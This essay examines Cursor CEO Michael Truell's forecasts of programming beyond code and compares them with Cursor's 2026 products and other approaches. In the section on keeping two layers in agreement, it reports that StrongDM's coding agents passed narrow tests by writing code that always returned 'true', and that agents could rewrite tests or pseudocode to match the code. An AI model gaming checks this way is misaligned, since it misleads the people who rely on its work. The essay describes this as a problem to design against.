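# Michael Truell on programming after code: intent, taste and logic design

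## Who Michael Truell is and how he worded the claim in 2024 and 2025

Michael Truell is the co-founder and chief executive of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. He grew up in New York City, started programming at 11 to make his own mobile games, and was an intern at Google after his first year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern*. In 2022 he and three MIT classmates, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark, started Anysphere. They spent about six months on AI tools for mechanical engineers, a field none of them had trained in, and then switched to programming. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Truell dropped out of MIT, while the journalist Casey Newton, in *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*, says he graduated. SpaceX confirmed in June 2026 that it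 would buy Anysphere for $60 billion, and Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the sale was complete.

Code is text in a formal language, such as Python or TypeScript, that tells a computer exactly what to do. Programmers write it in a code editor, which works like a word processor but also colours the parts of the text, links each name to its definition and flags simple errors. In 2024 Cursor was a code editor, a modified copy of Microsoft's VS Code with AI built in. Its autocomplete, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edits and where in the file they will fall, and the programmer accepts each one with a single key. Cursor could also turn a typed instruction into code. By 2025 this feature had grown into agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps, such as editing files and running tests.

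Two more terms recur in the interviews. Pseudocode is a short, readable description of a program's logic that does not follow the strict rules of a programming language. Vibe coding, a term that dates from 2025, means building software with AI without looking at or understanding the code.

Truell claims that people will stop writing code and instead state their intent, meaning what the software should do and how it should look. People would still use their own taste to decide what gets built. He developed this wording in stages.

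### October 2024: a readable view of the code

All four founders appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2024 (*Transcript for Cursor Team*). When Fridman asked how programming would change over the coming months and years, Truell described a future in which the programmer is "in the driver's seat for a long time". At the time, he described the goal as speed and control, with the programmer able to modify anything and try the next version quickly. He contrasted this with the popular idea of talking to a chatbot as if it were an engineering department, which he disliked mostly because it gives up control.

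In that answer, Truell kept code but proposed that programmers could choose how closely they look at it. A programmer might read a codebase (all the code behind a product) as pseudocode, edit the pseudocode, and have the matching changes appear in the formal code underneath. In an online shop's software, for instance, the refund rules might fill a few plain lines, and changing "30 days" to "60 days" there would change every file that depends on the rule. The programmer could still edit the formal code by hand. Truell introduced the proposal as "one weird idea", then called it "a fuzzy idea" and added that time would tell whether it works.

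Truell said that the engineering he and his colleagues enjoy consists of "tons of tiny micro decisions" about what exactly to build, along with trade-offs such as speed against cost. He wanted humans to keep making those decisions. Outsiders, he said, imagine that engineers just carry out a finished specification. He expected taste and creative ideas to matter more, and boilerplate, the repetitive code that most programs need, to matter less. He said carefulness was really important for programmers at the time but might come to matter "a little bit less".

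The word "intent", which Truell later made central to his account, came up in this conversation when his co-founders explained Tab. Asif argued that once a programmer has made an intention clear, the remaining keystrokes contain no new information, so the model should supply them. Sanger supported this with a measurement showing that code is more predictable to language models, character for character, than ordinary language. Lunnemark said that someone pressing Tab is "injecting intent all the time", because each suggestion is a chance to accept, reject or type a few more characters. In this sense, intent is something a programmer expresses while editing code and does not yet replace the code itself.

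Fridman ended by reading out the company's manifesto, "Engineering Genius", which has the same emphasis. It discusses the engineer of the future at length but never mentions an end to code. The founders called their company an applied research lab and said they were building "a human AI programmer" an order of magnitude more effective than any single engineer. This hybrid engineer would have effortless control over the codebase and would type "no low entropy keystrokes", meaning none that a model could have predicted. The manifesto's boldest claim is that people working with AI would "outsmart and out engineer the best pure AI systems".

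### May 2025: "a world kind of after code"

In *The rise of Cursor*, a Lenny's Podcast episode published on May 1, 2025, Truell now gave the goal as "to invent a new type of programming", in which a person describes to the computer, as concisely as possible, their intent for how the software should work and look. He called the result "a world kind of after code". The host, Lenny Rachitsky, said that Truell had done only one other podcast, Fridman's.

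Truell's idea, still fuzzy the previous October, had become his main proposal. People would work on a written representation of the software's logic that "does look more like English", or in a programming language that had evolved towards pseudocode. Either would be much shorter than millions of lines of code, and a person could point at any part of it and change it. Truell presented this as an alternative both to keeping programming much as it is and to programming by chatbot.

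Rachitsky then restated the idea in stronger terms. As he understood it, people would stop even seeing code and would see "English sentences" instead, and the shift would begin within a year. Truell told Lenny's Podcast that "it ends up looking like that" but did not address the timetable. He added that the change would come through existing professional engineers, with humans still in control.

Truell described the programmer's new role in the same conversation, saying that being an engineer "will start to feel like being a logic designer." The work would be about specifying how everything should behave, and a little less about how the machine does it. Of his 2024 and 2025 interviews, only the one on Lenny's Podcast is confirmed to contain the phrase. It occurs there twice, but the first is a clip of the second that the producers placed at the top of the episode. The phrase is milder in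 context, because Truell was describing how the work would feel, not proposing a job title.

Truell named taste as the skill that would gain value, by which he meant having the right idea of what to build, in a program's logic as much as in its looks. He repeated his point about carefulness from the Fridman interview, this time contrasting it with taste. He said engineers would move "a little bit" from carefulness towards taste, and that "we're very far from this right now". Lenny's Podcast made a stronger claim on its episode page, listing taste and logic design as skills that will become more valuable than "technical coding ability". Truell had described a shift from carefulness towards taste and had not ranked either against the ability to code.

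### June 2025: higher-level, and "less like English"

Several more interviews followed within weeks. Around the start of June, Stratechery (2025), a newsletter on the technology business, published one that it described as about AI coding and "the critical point of integration in the AI value chain". That description concerns which companies will profit and does not address what might follow code.

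Y Combinator's *Cursor CEO* (2025), an episode that the start-up investor released on June 11, deals more directly with the subject. Y Combinator introduced Truell as "betting on a future beyond code". A machine-written summary by the note-taking service TwinMind gives the gist of what he said, but not his exact words. According to the summary, Truell wants to replace coding with something much better, where a person describes what they want and it gets built. Programming languages would evolve to a higher level, and people would also change software by pointing at things on the screen and adjusting them. Programmers would always need taste and would keep control over the finest details, but they would no longer translate their ideas by hand into loops and if-statements.

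Truell also spoke that month at Y Combinator's AI Startup School in San Francisco. In the recording, Y Combinator's *Michael Truell* (2025), he says the founders turned to programming because they saw a chance "for all of coding to change in the next 5 years". He had told Fridman much the same, that in late 2022 all of programming seemed bound to flow through AI models. The founders had therefore expected a complete change since Cursor began, and in 2025 Truell added a description of what would come afterwards.

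On June 17 he appeared on Notion's *First Block* (2025), a series in which founders talk about starting their companies. Buteau's *Lessons from Michael Truell* quotes the interview from automatic captions, which can get single words wrong, but the relevant lines are clear enough. Truell repeated his goal from May almost word for word, saying that building software should be about specifying how it works and how it looks. He again wanted a written representation of the logic that people can point at and understand, but this time he said that it looks "less like English" and more like "the evolution of a formal programming language to be higher level".

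Seven weeks earlier he had said "more like English". The two remarks are fairly easy to reconcile, because they are probably comparisons with different things. On Lenny's Podcast Truell was comparing with today's code and its "hard to understand symbols". On First Block he may have been comparing with the plain-English requests that people type into vibe coding tools, since he also said there that Cursor is not a vibe coding platform. In May he had mentioned a programming language evolving towards pseudocode, so a notation easier to read than TypeScript and stricter than English could fit both descriptions.

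Still, in May Truell went along with a host who spoke of English sentences. An English sentence can have two readings, whereas the rules of a formal language determine what each line does. Anyone building the new notation would have to decide early whether it was English or a formal language, and Truell did not settle this in his 2025 interviews.

On First Block, he also described the programmer's role more cautiously than talk of a world after code suggests. He said Cursor aspires to let professional developers "step up a level of abstraction", but that on a codebase shared with dozens, hundreds or thousands of other people, "you still have to look at the code".

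### August and December 2025: minimal intent and shaky foundations

Truell's own strongest wording comes from the August 4 episode of Decoder, a podcast from The Verge. He told guest host Newton that he wanted a world where people develop professional-grade software "perhaps without even really looking at the code". They would give the computer "the minimal intent necessary", and it would fill in the gaps. He twice spoke of replacing code, or much of coding, "with something better".

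He was less specific about what that something is than he had been in May and June. He talked of lifting programmers to "ever-higher levels of abstraction" and of building the "pane of glass" through which they work. He dwelt on how programmers would delegate to many AI helpers running in parallel and step in where useful. They would need to understand the results without reading every line. He still had professionals in mind. He said building software would eventually become far more accessible, but a world where anyone can do it was "a decent bit away".

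This is hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman in October 2024, when he described the small decisions as central to engineering and the reason to keep a human in charge. If a programmer states only the minimum and the computer fills in the rest, the computer makes many of those decisions. The two positions are consistent only if "minimal" covers every decision the programmer cares about, and people often find out which ones those are only after seeing the result.

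At the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in December 2025, Truell said that "more and more, you can take a step back from the code" and ask an AI to do whole tasks from end to end. He then warned against stepping back too far, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*.

Truell defined vibe coding as a method in which "you kind of close your eyes" and ask the AI to build the thing. He compared it to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing about the wiring or what lies under the floorboards. That may do for a quick mock-up of a game or a website, but when AI builds on "shaky foundations" and people keep adding floors, he said, "things start to kind of crumble". He had said in May that vibe coders soon end up with something too big for them to change. In the December remarks, he described the programmer as an expert who goes into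 the details of the code in some places and delegates in others, but he did not say what would replace code.

Truell presented not looking at the code as a goal in August and warned against it in December. He did not contradict himself, because he was describing the future in August and current practice in December. But the warning makes the goal conditional, since people can safely stop reading code only once they have something else to read that shows them how the software works.

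### Control stays, delegation grows

In every interview whose wording is on record, Truell kept the human in control and professional programmers as his intended users. But his estimate of how much they could hand over rose considerably. In October 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that handing work to a chatbot suits a well-specified bug, but "that's not most of programming". In May 2025 he said on Lenny's Podcast that background agents are especially useful for tasks like bug fixes, and that this is "definitely not all of programming". By August he saw more and more of programming moving towards delegation, and in December he said programmers could already ask for tasks to be done end to end.

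The meaning of "intent" also changed. The founders had first used the word for what a programmer conveys edit by edit, with the code in view. By August 2025 Truell was using it for a short statement made in advance, which leaves much more for the computer to work out. The written representation of logic would partly make up for this, since a person could inspect and correct it after the AI had done its part. It was also the part of his claim that he described least consistently. In 2024 he described it as a view of the code, then as something closer to English, and then as a higher-level formal language.

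Cursor's later wording is more modest than "after code". When its sale to SpaceX closed in August 2026, the company said it aimed to help people "spend less time writing code and more time solving harder problems".

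## The argument for a written layer above code, and its difficulties

Truell gave his reasons for a written layer above code a few at a time, across several interviews. Together they make an argument in four steps:

1. Good engineering consists of many small decisions about what to build.
2. A chat box is too imprecise for people to express those decisions, so the AI makes them instead.
3. Nobody can read every line that AI writes, and in professional work nobody can safely ignore the code.
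4. People therefore need a shorter written account of the logic that they can read, point at and edit.

Truell assumes human control more than he argues for it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said people will want to make the small decisions "as long as humans are actually the ones designing the software", as opposed to a company run by AIs. On Lenny's Podcast, he gave two reasons for human control: the AI of the time could not do everything, and he and his co-founders personally wanted people to keep control. The first reason weakens as models improve.

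According to a machine-written summary of his Y Combinator interview, Truell said a text box would be imprecise even if the AI could code as well as a person. A text box can hold a ten-page specification, but people type requests like "change this about my app" outside the app, where they can't point at what they mean. After two hundred such requests, no single text sets out what the software is now supposed to do.

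Truell told Newton that neither ignoring code entirely nor reading it line by line would work for professionals. He said that a company like Salesforce has tens of millions of lines, and that ignoring them fails because a change in one place has unforeseen effects elsewhere.

He also told Newton that programmers use a programming language both to specify exactly what the computer should do and to look up exactly how the software works now. The written layer would have to serve both purposes. He called the idea "a bit risky" and expected people to work this way "for a while", so he may see it as temporary.

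The last step does not strictly follow from the others. If the earlier steps are right, people need some way to make and check decisions without reading all the code. They could use a readable text, but they could also thoroughly test the running software.

### Taste and logic design

Truell said on Lenny's Podcast that people hear "taste" and think of smooth animations and colours. He meant "having the right idea for what should be built", and conceded that the word may be "a little bit of a misnomer" for anything that isn't visual. "Judgement" would probably have caused less confusion.

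Truell divided the definition of a piece of software into how it looks and how it works. Designers already have excellent tools for how it looks. He said code is the best representation anyone has of the logic, and that sketches and written notes are poor substitutes. A logic designer would use the written layer to design a program's behaviour, much as a visual designer designs its screens. The job would shift towards what he called "the whats", meaning what the software should do.

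The line between what software does and how it does it is not always clear. Suppose an online shop updates its stock count once an hour because updating it on every sale costs more. An engineer would call this a matter of how, but the shop will now sometimes sell things it does not have, and to a customer whose order is cancelled, that is part of what the software does. Truell himself counted trade-offs between speed and cost among the decisions he wanted people to keep.

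The Y Combinator summary also says he calls taste "irreplaceable", while noting that a model's sense of aesthetics improves with training on collected data. If so, the claim can't rest on AI being unable to learn good taste. It is easier to defend as a claim about whose wishes count. A model may know what a sensible refund policy looks like, but it can't know which policy a shop's owner wants until the owner decides.

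### A refund rule in three forms

Suppose the owner types "Let customers get a refund within 14 days" into a chat box. The AI has to decide whether customers get money or store credit, whether clearance items count, and what happens on day 20. The owner may learn what it decided from a customer's complaint.

In a written layer, the same rule might take five lines of pseudocode:

```
When a customer asks for a refund:
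    refuse if the item was a final-sale item
    within 14 days of purchase, refund the card
    within 60 days of purchase, give store credit
    after that, refuse
```

The owner can see all three decisions here and change any of them by editing a few words. The code underneath, in Python, might look like this:

```python
def decide_refund(order, requested_at):
    if order.final_sale:
        return Refusal("final sale")
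    bought = order.purchased_at.date()
    days = (requested_at.date() - bought).days
    if days <= 14:
        return CardRefund(order.price_paid)
    if days <= 60:
        return StoreCredit(order.price_paid)
    return Refusal("too late")
```

The example favours Truell so far, but "within 14 days" is still ambiguous. Suppose a customer in New York buys something at 23:30 on 1 March. In UTC, the worldwide reference time that many servers use for their records, it is 04:30 on 2 March. The customer asks for a refund at 10:00 New York time on 16 March. By New York dates that is 15 days after the purchase, so the request is late and earns only store credit, but by UTC dates it is 14 days and the customer gets the money back.

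The pseudocode fits both readings. The Python gives one answer, but which one depends on the time zone another part of the program used to record the two times. Nothing in these ten lines shows that, so someone reading every line could easily miss it.

The owner could repair the pseudocode by writing "within 14 calendar days, by the date in the customer's time zone". But every such repair makes the text longer, and somebody has to think of it first. Otherwise the AI decides what the text leaves open.

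### Is plain language exact enough?

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short note from the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in ordinary language. People had long resented the care that formal notation demands, and some proposed machines that would take instructions in ordinary language instead. Dijkstra thought formal notation was a help because a formal text has to obey a few simple rules, which exclude all sorts of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in one's native tongue. He wrote that ordinary language feels natural because it is easy to use for making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He pointed to mathematics, which in his account stalled while it relied on words and pictures and advanced once Descartes, Leibniz and others gave it symbols.

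Dijkstra also wrote that the early high-level languages were an improvement because many silly mistakes produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. The refund pseudocode does badly by that standard because its gap about time zones triggers no error message, and some customers get the wrong refund.

Truell has a partial reply to Dijkstra's objection, since he rejects the chat box on similar grounds and wants something people can edit precisely. But he told Newton that programming languages would become "higher level and less formal", and the objection applies to the "less formal" part.

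Truell's co-founder Arvid Lunnemark gave a better reply on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He had spent about five days on a change that affected the whole codebase. He hoped that in future he could show the AI a couple of examples and have it apply them everywhere, pausing for his input on any case the examples did not cover. Dijkstra was writing about machines that carry out nonsensical instructions without objection, whereas a language model can detect that "14 days" has two readings and prompt the owner to choose one. How much this helps depends on whether the model raises the ambiguities that matter without overwhelming the owner with questions about the rest.

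Dijkstra ended by guessing that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. Companies have since made them, and Simon Willison's experience offers some support for the view that they are hard to use. Willison, a programmer who now types almost none of his own code, said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (2026) that working well with coding agents takes "every inch" of his 25 years of experience and leaves him worn out by late morning.

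### Deciding and expressing

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the American computer scientist Frederick Brooks raised a different doubt, about how much any better notation could help. He divided the difficulty of software into essence, which is working out a precise and very detailed design, and accident, which is putting that design into a form the machine can run. He wrote that the hard part is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

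Brooks's argument is partly arithmetic. If expressing the design takes nine-tenths of the work, eliminating that part makes the work ten times faster. If it takes half, the work can become at most twice as fast. Brooks believed that the thinking already took most of the time. Truell believes nearly the opposite. He told Newton that things that are "pretty simple to describe" take many thousands of hours and large teams to build. Brooks would probably have questioned the word "simple". The eight-word description of the refund rule, for example, leaves out most of what the shop has to decide.

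Brooks also warned that descriptions of a program that leave out its complexity often leave out its essence, because the details are the substance of software. He cited the computer scientist David Parnas, who called "automatic programming" a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one currently available. Truell could accept that description of his own proposal, since Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But Parnas also argued that in most cases people have to specify the method of solution, not the problem. That is a difficulty for Truell's proposal, in which the programmer's job is supposed to be specifying what software should do.

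Brooks's argument is out of date on one point. He knew of a few narrow fields, such as sorting, where a computer could generate a program from a statement of the problem, but he found it hard to imagine the technique spreading to ordinary software. Language models now routinely generate ordinary software this way.

The best reply to Brooks comes from his own essay. He wrote that clients do not know what they want and can't specify a modern product correctly until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended rapid prototyping as one of the few methods that address the essence. AI has made prototypes much faster to build. Willison often builds three versions of a feature to see which works best, and says that an implementation that once took three weeks may now take three hours. So AI can help people decide what they want as well as express it, although Willison admits he isn't sure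 how to pick the best of the three.

This reply helps Truell less than it appears to. People judge a prototype by using it, so the reply supports fast AI more than a text that people read. Prototypes also typically skip the exceptions, as Brooks noted. An owner who tries the refund page in the afternoon will not discover what happens to purchases made just before midnight.

### Keeping two layers in agreement

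A written layer adds the work of keeping the pseudocode and the code consistent, since whenever someone edits one, the other has to change to match. Dijkstra had this kind of work in mind when he wrote that a new interface, as well as dividing labour between person and machine, adds the work of communicating across it.

Suppose an engineer at the shop, tired of complaints about time zones, changes the refund period in the code from 14 days to 15 to allow a day's grace, but leaves the pseudocode at 14. A week later the owner edits the line about store credit, the AI regenerates the code from the pseudocode, and the day's grace disappears. If the AI instead updates the pseudocode to 15, the owner finds a refund policy that nobody chose. In both cases, the code and pseudocode have disagreed, and someone has to decide which is right.

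Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, avoid the problem by working in one direction. Programmers edit the source and almost never touch the output, and the compiler translates by fixed rules. Truell's 2024 version was harder to build because he wanted people to be able to edit at both levels. An AI translator also has more freedom than a compiler. Given the same five lines, it could write a program that counts days in UTC on one run and in New York time on another, and both programs would be consistent with the text.

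Letting the AI do the checking creates a further difficulty, which the security-software company StrongDM encountered with tests. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes agents that passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". A test kept alongside the code, he writes, "can be lazily rewritten to match the code", and the code can change just to pass the test. An agent that is free to edit pseudocode could likewise make it match the code, and the two layers would then agree whether or not the code did what the owner wanted.

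The most promising fix is to give one layer authority over the other, as compilers do. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that StrongDM tried something close to this with Attractor, a coding agent it released as three text files of detailed specification and no code. A note told users to feed the files to their own coding agent. With only the specification to maintain, there is no second text to drift away from it. But people can't then safely adjust the code by hand, which Truell had promised they could do, because the next run may overwrite their changes.

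### How much would be left to read

Truell gave Newton a rough estimate that the written layer would have hundreds of thousands of lines instead of millions. At two seconds a line, five million lines would take about 2,800 hours to read. A text of 500,000 lines would take about 280 hours, or seven full working weeks, which is still too long for anyone to read it all.

In the refund example, ten lines of Python became five lines of pseudocode. A tenfold reduction would leave a single line for the rule, about as long as the original chat request. Repetitive code for storing records or drawing screens should shrink much more than the refund rule did, so a tenfold reduction overall is plausible. But the example suggests that business rules, which people most need to read, would shrink least.

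Truell would presumably answer that nobody needs to read it all. In 2024 he imagined programmers choosing how closely to view each part of a codebase, and StrongDM has its agents do something similar, using summaries at several levels of detail that they can scan and then expand. This works well for a reader who knows where to look, but less well for catching the knock-on effects that Truell gives as his reason for not ignoring code. For example, a change to the shop's loyalty points may break refunds without anyone opening the refund rules.

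### Software from plain requests

Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, wants a billion people to make software. In Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, he says programming became an expert's job largely because its tools grew more complicated, and he saw no intrinsic reason for that. Replit handles things like databases and hosting so that users can concentrate on their ideas. He argues that a Cursor user still has to design the larger system or work with an engineer who does. In one of his examples, a salesperson on a call asks Replit's agent for a prototype of what the customer has just described and shows it on the spot.

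Masad has a good case for work like that. The salesperson can see at once whether the prototype does what it needs to, and most of the small decisions inside it do not matter. Truell's reply to this kind of vision, in his conversation with Newton, was about how many people want to build software. Even if anyone could, he expected about 5 percent of people, those who care a great deal about tools, to make most of what everyone else uses. That may well be right, but it does not show that plain requests are too imprecise for the people who do want to build.

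Willison's distinction is more useful. He says to "go wild" if bugs can hurt only the person who made the software, but to take more care once other people use it. By that standard, the salesperson's prototype is safe, but the shop's refund rule needs more care.

### Code that nobody reads

StrongDM is the more serious challenge, because its engineers are professionals who do what Truell says will not work. In July 2025 McCarthy started a three-person AI team there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Willison visited that October and was struck that the product manages users' permissions across connected services, because security software is about the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

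The team relies on specifications and extensive testing instead of reading the code. People supply the specifications and "scenarios", which describe something a user tries to do from start to finish. The team often stores the scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't see them and write code just to pass them. It also had agents build working imitations of Slack, Google Docs and four other services, and simulated users run thousands of scenarios an hour against these. An AI judges the results. The team measures success by what it calls satisfaction, the share of all these runs that would probably satisfy the user.

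StrongDM's approach is quite different from the vibe coding that Truell warns about, and it keeps part of his proposal, since people still write down what the software should do. He and StrongDM differ on how to check that the software does it. Truell would have people read an account of the logic, while StrongDM watches how the software behaves.

Watching behaviour provides evidence from the real program rather than from a description that may no longer match it. But it covers only the cases that a person or model thought to include. StrongDM's method would catch the New York refund only if a scenario involved a purchase close to midnight and the judge knew which answer the shop wanted. The error could go unnoticed indefinitely in a program with a satisfaction score of 99 percent, while someone reading a written rule could at least ask what "day" means.

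The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage has room for improvement. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month and says he would find the approach far less interesting if it costs that much.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work, but no person reviewed StrongDM's code, wrote the test that validated it or built the imitation service it ran against.

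## What Cursor built, and how its figures compare with Truell's forecasts

In 2025 Truell described a written layer in which people would design a program's logic, and AI helpers to which they would delegate more and more of the work. In 2026 Cursor mostly built the helpers. It also let people point on the screen to what they want changed, but none of its main releases that year was an editable pseudocode view of a program.

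### The "third era" post

On February 26, 2026, Truell published *The third era of AI software development* on Cursor's blog. He divided programming with AI into eras by how much a programmer hands over at a time. In the first, Cursor's Tab feature predicted the next few edits. In the second, programmers directed agents step by step, checking each result before giving the next instruction. In the third, which he said was arriving, programmers rely on cloud agents that work on remote computers without anyone watching, often for hours and many at once.

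Truell described the programmer's new job as building the "factory" that makes the software. The gu-log blog post *Cursor's CEO Says It Out Loud* (2026) explains this with the example of a fried chicken stand. The owner used to do the frying but now has six employees, and decides what to stock, how hot the oil should be and whether the food is good enough. A factory owner in this sense assigns work and inspects the results, whereas a logic designer edits a description of how the program behaves.

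Truell supported the post with figures from Cursor, which the software news site InfoQ (2026) repeated. In March 2025 Tab had 2.5 times as many users as agents, but by early 2026 agents had twice as many users as Tab. Cloud agents created 35 percent of the pull requests that Cursor's own engineers merged. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it is added to the main code.

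The user figures show that agents in general overtook Tab. They include agents that people direct step by step, so they don't show how many customers had reached the third era. Only the 35 percent figure covers cloud agents specifically, and it comes from engineers who build the product and have good reason to use it heavily. Truell nonetheless expected agents of this kind to do the vast majority of development work within a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO* (2026). That forecast runs until February 2027.

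Replying to Truell in *The Factory Model*, Osmani (2026) agreed that coding had changed dramatically but argued that the core of software engineering had not. He placed the change in a long history of programmers moving to higher levels of abstraction. The comparison fits the programmer's daily work, but programmers who moved up to Python or TypeScript still had an exact text to read at the new level, and a factory of agents doesn't provide one.

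### Cursor 3 and the programmers who still write code

Cursor released version 3 in April 2026. Truell and Asif, in *Meet the new Cursor*, wrote that over the previous year the company had moved from editing files by hand to "working with agents that write most of our code". Cursor built the new interface from scratch around those agents. A sidebar lists every agent running on the programmer's machine or in the cloud, including those started from a phone or a Slack message. A programmer can move a task to the cloud before closing the laptop and bring it back later to edit and test the result.

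Cloud agents return demos and screenshots so that people can check the agents' work. This is closer to StrongDM's method of watching how software behaves than to Truell's idea of reading its logic. A screenshot of the online shop's refund page would look normal even if the program counted the 14 days in the wrong time zone.

People can still open the files, review the changes line by line and switch back to the IDE (integrated development environment), the full code editor that Cursor began as. But Truell and Asif promised to keep investing in the IDE only "until codebases are self-driving". Lee Robinson, who leads developer education at Cursor, had been blunter in January, when he said at an event Cursor sponsored that "the IDE is kind of dead", according to Every's *What the Team Behind Cursor Knows About the Future of Code* (2026).

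In one online discussion, a commenter had no interest in swarms of agents and felt that companies were forcing them on everyone. Another had eagerly started running several agents, but mainly because waiting for a single one was boring and broke their concentration. A few comments can't show how common either view was. But other people may also run many agents because each one is slow, which is a weaker reason than wanting to work at a higher level.

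Those who stay in the editor also miss some new features. Design Mode, for example, is in the browser inside the new agents window and isn't available in the regular code editor, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *I can't see design mode*.

### Pointing, drawing and speaking

Design Mode is the Cursor feature that most clearly matches Truell's 2025 call for more than a text box. Cursor included it in version 3 and expanded it in June 2026. Nilsson, Huang and Lu begin from the same complaint in *Direct agents with visual prompts in Design Mode*, writing that chat is only "one interface" and that work on a program's appearance tends to be spatial.

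The user opens the running program in Cursor's browser and clicks on a button, circles a crowded area or describes a change aloud. They can also select two elements and ask the agent to make one match the other. For each selected element, Cursor sends the agent the element's identity in the code, including its component and current style settings, and a screenshot showing where the element sits on the page. The agent uses both to find and edit the right code, and the page reloads with the change while the user is already pointing at something else.

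This removes much of the guesswork from a request like "make this smaller" because the thing the user wants to change is visible. The shop's owner can click on the refund button and have it moved, but there is nothing on the page to click for the rule that purchases between 14 and 60 days old earn store credit. The owner could select the button and type a new rule, but that would still be a chat request, only with the button identified more clearly. So Design Mode mainly helps people specify how a program looks, for which Truell thought good tools already existed, and does much less for its logic.

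### Plans and specifications

Cursor's closest feature to logic design is Plan Mode, which it added in October 2025. Before changing any code, the agent searches the codebase, asks the programmer about unclear points and writes a plan as an ordinary text document. The programmer can edit the plan before telling the agent to carry it out. The terminal version of Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceX's AI business, has a similar mode whose steps people can review, according to Amplifying's *Grok Build*, an entry in an index of coding tools.

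A plan is readable and editable, and the agent's questions are the kind of help that Truell's co-founder Lunnemark hoped for in 2024. But a plan describes a change to the program, and Truell wanted a description of the program itself. A plan for the shop might read "add a 14-day limit to card refunds and update the tests". After six months and several more changes, the owner can't use that plan to find out the current refund rule.

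Specification-first tools come closer to Truell's forecast. Kiro, a code editor that Amazon Web Services previewed in July 2025, turns a request into three documents: requirements, a technical design and a list of tasks. It writes the requirements in a fixed pattern, such as "when a customer requests a refund after 60 days, the system shall refuse it". The pattern is stricter than ordinary English and easier to read than code, which is roughly how Truell described his notation in June 2025. The documents are kept with the code, and a developer can edit either and have the agent update the other. Kiro therefore approximates two editable layers fairly well, but it shares their main problem because it relies on an AI model rather than a fixed set of rules to keep them in agreement.

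GitHub released Spec Kit, a set of templates and commands for various coding agents, as open source in September 2025. It takes the agent from a specification of what to build and why to a technical plan, a task list and then the code. Separating the specification from the technical plan fits Truell's wish for engineers to concentrate on "the whats". But the specification is still prose, and nothing links its sentences to the code they govern. Neither tool lets someone view an existing codebase of several million lines as pseudocode and edit it in that form, as Truell proposed to Fridman.

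Cursor has tested how well agents can build software from a written description without people reading the code. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, set groups of agents to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. Planner agents split the goal into pieces, and cheaper worker agents wrote the code. The groups could not see the tests Lin used to score them. With the Grok 4.5 model, the newest system passed 80 percent of the tests in four hours, while an older version went off course and had to stop before its second hour.

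This is impressive, and it suggests that a good enough text can replace much instruction. But SQLite's documentation describes a finished program whose developers spent decades settling its details. Most teams start with something more like the shop owner's eight-word request. The remaining 20 percent would also matter a lot in a database that people relied on.

Cursor's engineers still use formal code for instructions that have to be exact. Lalkaka's October 2026 post *Introducing the Agent SDK*, which has a section headed "Define everything in code", announced the release of the framework the engineers use to build their own specialised agents, including one that reviews security.

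### Pull requests and the forecasts of 2025

In mid-2025 Truell forecast that within 6 to 12 months engineers would hand over 20 to 25 percent of their jobs to AI from end to end. In his optimistic "bull case", AI would do more than half of programming in about a year. Cursor's 35 percent doesn't confirm the first forecast, because the two percentages measure different things, even though Cursor's figure is higher and came within the forecast's 6 to 12 months.

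Pull requests vary widely in size, so agents that create 35 percent of them could be doing a small or large share of the work. Suppose a team merges 100 in a week and cloud agents created 35 of them. If each of those would have taken a person one hour, and each of the other 65 took five hours, the agents did 35 of 360 hours' work, or about 10 percent. If each of the agents' pull requests would have taken a person five hours, and each of the others took one, the agents did 175 of 240 hours' work, or about 73 percent.

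Engineers also do work that never appears in a pull request, such as talking to customers, choosing between designs and dealing with failures. If programming takes half of the week, the 10 percent in the example becomes 5 percent of the job. Agents also create some work, because somebody has to describe each task and review the result. A count of merged pull requests leaves out the rejected ones and the time people spent finding out what was wrong with them.

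Cursor's later figures show how easily the count can grow. In September 2026 it launched Projects, which directs thousands of agents on long pieces of work. Robbins and Lindh report in *Introducing Projects* that new users merge 30 percent more pull requests, and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. One engineer runs a Project that keeps the design of Cursor's screens consistent and is on track to touch 20 to 100 pull requests a day. The company has also spread single migrations from one underlying technology to another over a few hundred pull requests. These are useful jobs to hand over, but an engineer who merges six times as many pull requests this way hasn't necessarily done six times as much work. The people who chose to work mainly in Projects may also have had more repetitive work to begin with.

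The bull case did better than the job forecast, at least inside Cursor. Truell and Asif say that agents write most of the company's code. If "programming" means producing code, that puts the agents' share over half by April 2026, slightly ahead of schedule. If it means the whole process from end to end, Cursor had made less progress. In the same post, Truell and Asif complained that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents" and jumping between conversations. Zakariasson (2026), a Cursor engineer, likewise describes only parts of the product and organisation as running fairly autonomously in the talk *Building your own software factory*.

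A better test would compare how long whole projects take. One example is from November 2026, when the company used its own agents to rewrite its desktop application. Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that a small group of staff finished the rewrite in a few weeks, instead of the several months they had first planned. That saved a lot of time even if the original estimate was somewhat generous. But the result can't be converted into a percentage of anyone's job, and the company chose which project to publicise.

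### Fleets of agents and the driver's seat

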